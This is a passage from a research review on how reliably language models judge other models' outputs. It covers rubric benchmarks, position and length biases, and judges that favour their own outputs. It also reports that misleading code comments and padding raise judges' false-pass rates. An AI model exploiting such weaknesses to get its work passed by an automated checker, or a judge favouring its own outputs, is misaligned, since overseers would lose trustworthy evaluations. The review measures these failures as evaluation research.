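| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
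| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The best judges are about as accurate as people, at least on these criteria. The human reference is the average of two groups that labelled every case independently. On coding runs, the groups scored 94.8 and 86.2, and GPT-5.4 scored between them. The comparison slightly favours people because the correct labels came from settling the two groups' disagreements.

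Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, was barely better than guessing on research reports. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3.5-9B is about as small and scored 88.1. Llama is an older model, from 2024, and was the only judge in the test without a reasoning mode. A result reported only for "a small judge" is therefore hard to interpret without the model's name.

Small differences in the coding column are less reliable than they look because only 145 of the 843 coding cases are failures. If these are spread evenly, each type of criterion has about 36, and one extra false pass would lower a judge's overall score by about 0.35 points. Eight or nine extra false passes could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The benchmark also leaves out criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several independent conditions. People often write such criteria, so accuracy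 on an unedited rubric would probably be lower.

Some judges checked form more accurately than substance. When judging research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format criteria but 86.4 on reasoning criteria. Gemini scored about the same on both, at 95.6 and 95.7.

### The mistakes judges make

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' errors and found two main kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, which produces false passes. In the second, the judge adds a demand the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording, and fails an output that should have passed.

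This example, condensed from a real case, shows how a judge can pass a response that should fail. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks it to paste a key from a file, it refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the response because the assistant kept the key secret, which is true but irrelevant to the criterion. The response should fail because the assistant paraphrased the rule when it explained its refusal.

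The leading judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, also made different mistakes. The sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were permissive, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A judge chosen for its strictness on one task may therefore be lenient on another.

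Telling the judge to be strict had erratic results. With an instruction to pass only explicit and complete fulfilment, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding runs and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, although Kimi was the strongest of the six models in this test. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 29 failed coding cases, so a few verdicts could produce changes of this size. Taking a majority of repeated verdicts helped more consistently. Most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, because further votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

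### Harder criteria and disputed labels

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its benchmark of 3,486 cases tests whether judges can tell if a response followed one specific instruction, such as a length limit or a required order. It excludes criteria on which four judge models agreed immediately. If the four agreed after a second, closer look, the case went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed their arguments, and the case went into the hard set if both reached the same verdict.

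GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4 on the 2,034 easy cases but 56.0 on the 1,452 hard ones. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7, GPT-5.1 72.3 and Gemini-3-Pro 83.0. o3 scored highest, at 84.8, but it had helped to set the labels.

The hard set consists entirely of cases that had divided other judges, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary criteria. Some of the labels are probably also wrong, because people who checked a sample of 160 cases agreed with only 85.0% of the labels. A judge that always matched human opinion might therefore score only about 85.

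Pan and colleagues also show how such disagreements affect a benchmark result. They had three judges measure the share of requirements met by one set of Qwen2.5-7B responses. GPT-4o put it at 80% and GPT-5.1 at 55%. The range narrowed to 62–74% when the judges assessed each criterion separately and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. This test had no human labels, but GPT-4o's 80% was probably too generous, since GPT-5.1 was the more accurate judge on the hard cases.

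Judges had trouble verifying formatting, whether a response stayed in its assigned role, and whether it completed the task. Programs can check some of these things more reliably. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, many of which could be checked with a few lines of code.

### Does the rubric change the score?

A judge's scores might agree with people's even if the rubric has little effect on them, because the model can already recognize coherent writing. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving judges increasingly detailed instructions. The first prompt was only an instruction to rate quality from 1 to 5. The second also named the criterion, for example "logicality". The third added a definition of the criterion and a description of every score, from a story "full of absurd things" to one that fully agrees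 with common sense.

They also tried perplexity, which uses no prompt or rubric. It measures how well a language model predicts a text, word by word, and a low value means the text was predictable. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over criteria from eight datasets. All the judges are now out of date.

| Judge | Perplexity | "Rate the quality" | Criterion named | Full rubric |
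|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4-Turbo, naming the criterion added 0.054, and the definition and score descriptions added another 0.001. In the 2023 G-Eval tests, most of the gain came from the task description and criterion that a person had written. Given these figures, much of that gain may have come from telling the judge which quality to rate, and little from the careful wording.

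The wording did matter in some cases, though the averages don't show it. On one collection of generated stories, where the criteria were less familiar, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the general request to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. A model's training data presumably includes many discussions of coherence, but the model can't infer what a particular author means by an unusual term.

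On SummEval's fluency criterion, perplexity correlated better with human ratings (0.430) than any of the three prompts did (about 0.31 each). A good match with human ratings on such a criterion is therefore no evidence that a judge used its instructions. Perplexity was a poor substitute on other criteria, such as groundedness in chat replies, where its correlation was close to zero for two of the four models that Murugadoss and colleagues tested.

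Rewording a rubric doesn't help a judge that can't do the task. On logical correctness, GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. All the judges except GPT-4-Turbo gave mostly high scores and regularly rated illogical answers as very good. They over-credited these answers even though the criteria explicitly covered correctness.

### From criterion scores to an overall verdict

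Many rubrics ask for scores on several criteria and then for an overall verdict, which raises the question of whether the verdict follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion mattered for the request, and then gave its verdict. Feuer and colleagues looked for the weights that best predict the verdict from the five scores:

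verdict ≈ b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style

They also tried a more flexible formula that included squares and products of the scores. If a judge always derived its verdict from the scores in the same way, a formula like this would predict nearly all of the variation in its verdicts. The better of the two formulas left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 51.9% for QwQ-32B and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The unexplained share for DeepSeek-R1-32B rose to about 90% when the model judged without reasoning first.

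DeepSeek did not necessarily ignore 90% of its rubric, because the instructions allow the weights to change from one request to the next. A judge could follow them by considering only correctness in a maths problem and only style in a poem, and no single set of weights would fit both verdicts. When a program could not find a verdict in the judge's reply, it recorded "no preference", which adds variation unrelated to the criteria. The differences between judges are still large, even though they were all given the same rubric.

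The scores on the five criteria also rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Better answers may well be better in several ways at once, but with correlations this high, the five scores are close to a single score for general impression. A separate correctness score therefore offers little protection against over-crediting an answer that merely makes a good impression. This evidence comes from one benchmark and from judges that are no longer current.

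### Reversing the answer or the criterion

A more direct test is to change the answer and see whether the verdict changes with it. Bagaria and colleagues took 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each. For each conversation, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer separately. Of the 500 pairs, 493 were usable.

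| Verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good answer passes (correct) | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both fail | 112 | 22.7% |
| Only the bad answer passes | 88 | 17.8% |

The judge thus passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Overall, it passed 293 of the 493 good answers and 195 of the 493 bad ones, for a false-pass rate of 40% and a balanced accuracy of 0.60.

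One weakness of the test is that Mistral-7B, a small and old model, may not have been able to write an answer that met a clinician's criterion. If both answers in a pair lacked the correct dose, for example, the judge was right to fail both. But faulty pairs can't easily explain the whole result, because 62% of the pairs would have to be faulty, and Bagaria and colleagues had checked the answers by hand.

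The other is the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which is also weak elsewhere, with a balanced accuracy of only 65.2 on the easy cases in RubricEval. Its failures are weak evidence about stronger models. The best judges of 2026 do respond to both the answer and the criterion, since a judge that ignored them could not have reached 94.7 on RuVerBench.

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer the same and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with Llama's. That expectation is doubtful, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If the original criterion requires the correct dose and the reversed one requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. The judge found both criteria unmet in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. Some of those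 verdicts must have been correct, and rejecting an answer under both criteria is the opposite of over-crediting it.

In the third experiment, Bagaria and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. They see this as a warning that the wording of a criterion can determine the verdict in advance. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact dose, for example, and pass one that requires only general advice. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would show how much of the effect comes from the judge.

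### When models write the rubric

Having a model write the criteria could save people work. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, received a description of a task and wrote their own criteria, with definitions and scales. They then used these criteria to score texts from four datasets.

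Each model produced five to eight criteria per dataset, and many matched criteria that people had written for the same data. The match was better for conversations, where every criterion from some models had a human counterpart, than for summaries of biomedical articles, where only a third to a half of Llama's did. A model that lacks specialist knowledge of what matters in such a summary tends to produce general criteria like clarity.

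The models applied their own criteria fairly consistently. When Siro and colleagues added a few scored examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's scores for answers to user requests correlated at 0.82 with its scores without examples. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. When the models applied human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at around 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and requests, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. The judges were therefore least reliable on the tasks where facts mattered most, and writing their own rubrics is unlikely to make up for knowledge they lack.

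### What hand-written rubrics are good for

A hand-written rubric needs no training data, so someone who wants to know whether a support agent explained the refund policy can write that question down and have verdicts within minutes. Running the judge can also be cheap. Lee and colleagues paid about $22 to have GPT-4o apply their checklists to all 1,600 SummEval summaries.

People can also read the rubric and argue with it. Nagl considers this the best reason to use rubrics for legal exams, because a student can challenge the standard or how the judge applied it to a particular passage. An overall grade of 9 out of 18 gives the student much less to challenge. Human graders need the structure too. In one study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German law exams with a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average.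 However, a judge's explanation is less informative than it may appear, because a quoted passage shows what the judge was looking at but not that the passage meets the criterion.

A rubric that needs no training data still needs some labelled cases, because its author can't otherwise know how often the judge is wrong. Labels cost much more than the judge's verdicts. Those for RuVerBench took about 500 hours of skilled work, which Peng and colleagues value at roughly $24,500, or about $10 per case.

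## Biases unrelated to whether the output succeeded

A judge's score can depend on things unrelated to the output's quality, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt. Researchers measure a bias like this by changing only that one thing and checking whether the verdict changes. They often don't need human labels to do this. For example, if a judge prefers summary A when A comes first but summary B when B comes first, at least one verdict must be wrong.

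### G-Eval's own test

When Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, they checked whether it favoured text written by language models. They used pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, which people had already compared. People preferred the human summary in some pairs, preferred GPT-3.5's in others, and found the two equally good in the rest. GPT-4 then scored all the summaries with G-Eval.

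GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The differences were small, with all six averages between 3.75 and 4. GPT-4 agreed with people to some extent, scoring human summaries higher when people preferred them.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. Agreement among the people who compared them was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The other is that GPT-4 may score summaries by much the same criteria that GPT-3.5 used to write them. The researchers call the test preliminary and warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of people's.

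The low agreement also weakens the test, because different annotators would have put many of the pairs in different groups. A recorded preference for a human summary is therefore poor evidence that it was better. The summaries also differed in length, style and content, any of which could have affected the score. Later studies try to isolate these influences.

### Answer order

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They showed each judge pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, using pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with expert preferences. A judge that ignores order should pick the first answer half the time. Position bias is how far the judge's actual rate is from one half, so 0.10 means the judge picks the first answer 60% or 40% of the time.

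The table shows nine of the judges. The last column gives their agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively right.

| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Cohen's kappa (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.841 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.653 |
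| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.309 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.545 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.289 |

Newer models can be more biased than older ones. GPT-5.4 (2026) had almost twice the position bias of GPT-4o (2024). However, Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Position bias can also be close to zero when a judge is very sensitive to order. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is shown first on 10% of pairs and whichever is shown second on another 10%. These errors cancel out in the position bias, but the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, is 20%. Norman and colleagues measured the flip rate for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and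 Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark.

Flips were even more common in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all cut to about the same length. When the judges had to choose a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

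The favoured position depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Either way, it favoured the summary next to the article, as did the other judges in most layouts. Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. That is plausible, but the pairs on which a judge's choice changed with the order were hardly more similar than the rest.

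Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On SummEval summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, and its choices were split much more evenly between the two positions.

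The simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This removes the advantage of a favoured position, but it doubles the number of judgements and leaves no winner when the judge's choice changes with the order, which happens on more than half the pairs with DeepSeek-V3.1 in its worse layout.

Zarei and colleagues tried to reduce the flips by having judges analyse each summary against four criteria before comparing the two, and by allowing ties. Compared with judging the same criteria without either change, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. But much of the improvement came from ties. The same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and without human ratings it is impossible to tell how many of the ties were deserved. Disagreement also remained high, at a median of 43%, on informativeness,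 the criterion that depends most on content. When judges were asked only for an overall winner, adding a tie option usually increased disagreement, because they often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

### Why consistent verdicts can be wrong

A common check on a judge is to run it several times on the same prompts. A biased judge can still do well on this check, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability (0.992 out of 1), but also the strongest position bias and one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

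These reliability figures come from judges running at temperature 0, where a model's output hardly varies. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores could vary widely from run to run, almost arbitrarily in the worst case. Averaging repeated scores, as G-Eval does with GPT-4, reduces this random variation but not a consistent bias.

A judge's rate of agreement with people can also mislead. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues found gaps of this size for all 21 judges and attributed them to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because their estimate of chance agreement, about one third, would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% excludes pairs that the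 experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. Someone who wants to know whether outputs succeeded should therefore give more weight to benchmarks that label correctness.

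Norman and colleagues recommend minimum checks before relying on a judge: kappa as the main measure of agreement, both answer orders, at least three repeated runs, and one preference benchmark and one correctness benchmark. They also suggest that a highly consistent judge should have a position bias below 0.10. This limit is generous, since DeepSeek V3.2 would pass despite favouring one position by about 59 to 41.

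### Length

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The largest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length bias is much less of a problem than it was in 2023, at least with the one prompt they used. Correlations this low are a little surprising, because even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers somewhat if they tend to be more complete.

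Zarei and colleagues found a clear length effect in summaries. When the models had no length limit, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner, although the average difference was only about 14 words. When the researchers held every summary to 10% of its article's length, the average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57%.

Bias may not explain the whole drop. A longer summary has room for more facts, so it may have deserved some of its wins, and a length limit removes those facts along with any padding. A cleaner test would lengthen a summary without adding information.

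A length limit is still a sensible remedy when the texts are meant to do the same job. Asking for a particular length is not enough, because only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's came within 10% of the target. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words and send drafts back until they met the length requirement. But rewriting can change the content, and it doesn't help with outputs that can't be rewritten, such as the record of a finished agent run.

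### Preference for the judge's own outputs

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes a way to separate the two explanations by subtracting an independent estimate of the answers' quality from the score the judge gives them.

When a model gets a maths question wrong and then, as the judge, prefers its own answer to a correct one, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as bias.

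A reanalysis of experiments from four earlier papers compared how judges rated their own inferior answers with how they rated other models' inferior answers. One of the papers was a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which had linked judges' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise them. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after controlling for it. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of being the better answer, but it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. On open-ended requests, however, Qwen2.5-32B still favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

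The best evidence on self-preference in newer judges comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used yes/no criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdict was known. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own outputs by its false-pass rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

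The results varied by judge and task. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 235B showed no significant self-preference. On simple instructions, such as writing without commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the margin of error was wide enough that it may have had no bias.

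GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because the model was right in 97% of its verdicts on code. Its false-pass rate on other models' programs must therefore have been very low, so even a modest rate on its own programs would give a large ratio. Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's failing programs were just harder to spot. Among programs about equally difficult to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where it was 0.

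This check doesn't rule out another possible explanation. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. It would then pass its own failures more often than other models' failures without recognising or favouring its own work, and the effect on anyone who relies on the verdicts would be the same.

Self-preference can also change a benchmark result. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, measured against the majority verdict of five other models. Not every judge favours itself, though. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judges from 2024 and early 2025, and found that GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% higher than the other judges did, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% lower.

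Hiding who wrote an output is an easy first step towards reducing self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. In ordinary text, however, a judge may still recognise the style without a label.

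Pombal and colleagues found that judges favour outputs from related models as well as their own, so using a judge from a different model family avoids the most obvious conflict. This bias could apply to G-Eval's original test, in which GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5. Pombal and colleagues also took the majority verdict of five judges from different families, which reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings toward the group's consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Neither method can correct a bias that most of the judges share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that theirs might reinforce it.

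### The order and labels of the scores

A judge that scores one output at a time has no second answer to compare, but the order of the scores in the rubric could still affect its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a five-point scale as a multiple-choice question with five options. They rearranged the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would then choose the option in each position 20% of the time.

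On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the option listed last 31.4% of the time and the option listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last option 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. The order of the options changed which candidate answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. G-Eval avoids this by using a separate prompt for each criterion.

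Averaging scores over a few random orders of the options can reduce this bias with little extra compute. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did. But agreement with people improved mainly for judges with a strong bias. The correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval and hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of human-written stories.

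Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also changed the names of the scores. The table shows how well two judges' scores for 320 chatbot answers correlated with GPT-4.1's, which served as the standard.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 in ascending order | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Descending order | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.67 | 0.51 |
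| Roman numerals | 0.71 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o was much less sensitive than the small Qwen model. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as Roman numerals or a descending scale, because these sometimes improved agreement. But the best format varied with the judge and the dataset, so adopting one without testing it would be risky.

The largest effects came from adding a reference answer with a score attached. Li and colleagues used existing references that deserved a 5 and had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write others that deserved scores from 1 to 4. When the reference had a score below 5, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give answers a score close to the reference's. References with a score of 5 didn't pull scores toward their own in this way, and they generally produced the best agreement with human ratings. They also lowered DeepSeek-V3's scores, which without a reference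 were 5 out of 5 for more than half the answers in one dataset. However, this method requires a good reference, and in a 2023 test on summaries, adding a reference slightly lowered ChatGPT's agreement with human ratings.

### Surface changes to code

With code, researchers can change how an output looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per problem. They made six kinds of change that did not affect how the programs ran, then asked judges whether each program was correct.

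The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

| Version of the program | Correct programs passed | Incorrect programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without comments | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment calling the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
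| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

A two-word comment raised the false-pass rate by 12 percentage points. Comments that misdescribed the task had a larger effect in the opposite direction, making GPT-4o reject many correct programs. Random variable names made the code harder to read, yet GPT-4o passed more of the incorrect programs. The direction of an effect could also depend on the judge. Adding an unused function lowered GPT-4o's false-pass rate on Python but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 36.5% to 43.2%. All the judges in the study date from early 2025 or before, so current models may behave differently.

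Asking the judges to write test cases before judging did not remove these biases. Deleting comments first would remove four of the six biases, but not those caused by variable names or unused code, and GPT-4o's false-pass rate would only return to its original 37%. When the code can be run, real tests avoid the problem because comments and variable names don't change the result.

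## Why fluent wrong answers score well

Editing a program's comments or variable names can change a judge's verdict, even though the program runs exactly as before. A prose answer can look right in many more ways, and at least four causes could lead a judge to over-credit a fluent wrong answer.

| Cause | What the judge does | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Favours text it finds predictable | Rewording an answer changes its score, although the content stays the same |
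| Halo effect | Lets a good impression on one criterion raise its scores on others | A false but well-written text gets a better accuracy score when the judge also rates the writing |
| Inability | Can't solve the task, so it misses the error | Mistakes cluster on questions the judge gets wrong, and a reference answer removes them |
| Approval | Passes most of what it sees | The judge passes wrong answers even when it knows the right one |

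Inability and approval don't depend on fluency, since a judge with either problem would also pass clumsy wrong answers. But language models rarely write clumsily, so the four causes look alike in ordinary data. Counting how many wrong answers a judge passes therefore can't show that fluency is to blame. To show that, researchers have to change an answer's wording without changing whether it is correct, and only a few have done so.

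### Predictable text

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low for predictable text. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) grouped SummEval's news summaries by the rating that GPT-4 (June 2023 version) or human experts gave them, then used GPT-3 to calculate each group's average perplexity.

| Criterion | GPT-4 rated it 2 | GPT-4 rated it 5 | Experts rated it 2 | Experts rated it 5 |
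|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the pattern was stronger for GPT-4. For coherence, the gap between the two groups was 2.81 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for the experts. For fluency, where predictability is a reasonable clue, the gaps were almost the same. Consistency, the criterion that covers factual errors, fell in between, with gaps of 1.55 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the experts.

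GPT-4's ratings even varied with the perplexity of the news article. The summaries it rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, and those it rated 2 came from articles with an average of 8.32. For the experts, the two averages were nearly equal. However, these averages depend on how many summaries a rater gives each score. If a rater gives almost everything a 5, the average for that group will be close to the average for all the articles.

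Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar tendency in chatbot answers. They took 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two answers and sorted the pairs by difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested, all small models from 2023, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, this preference changed little when they had written one of the answers themselves, so familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer their own outputs. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but its perplexity was unavailable.

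More recent evidence suggests that predictability matters less. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for judging, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also tended to prefer English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

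All three studies are correlational. Some unmeasured factor might make an answer both less predictable and worse, and the comparison with human ratings only partly rules this out.

### Polish and padding

Some of the 419 answer pairs in LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark, contain a polished answer that doesn't follow the instruction and a plainer one that does. The two answers differ in content as well as polish, so a judge's wrong choice doesn't show which difference caused it.

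Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, controlled the content more closely. GPT-4o expanded 2,092 known correct answers into short explanations, then wrote a second version of each with one planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. The researchers made two altered versions of each pair, one with both answers polished and another with irrelevant text that roughly doubled the length of the wrong answer. A judge earned credit only if it chose the right answer in both the original pair and the altered one.

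Most of the seven judges did well on the full set. On the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% for both polish and padding, Llama-3.3-70B scored 73.9% for polish and 32.2% for padding, and GPT-4o scored 36.7% and 20.4%. Each score is the share of pairs that the judge got right in both the plain and the altered version, so a low score doesn't prove that the judge is sensitive to style. It may have missed the error in the plain pair too. But Llama's polish score means it got at least 73.9% of the plain pairs right, and it got only 32.2% right in both the plain and the padded version, so padding turned a right choice into a wrong one on at least 41.7% of these hard pairs. The same calculation gives at least 16.3% for GPT-4o and no evidence of an effect for Claude.

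The polish scores are less informative because both answers received the same treatment. No judge had to choose between a polished wrong answer and a plain right one, which is the case that matters most for over-crediting.

### Persuasive reasoning

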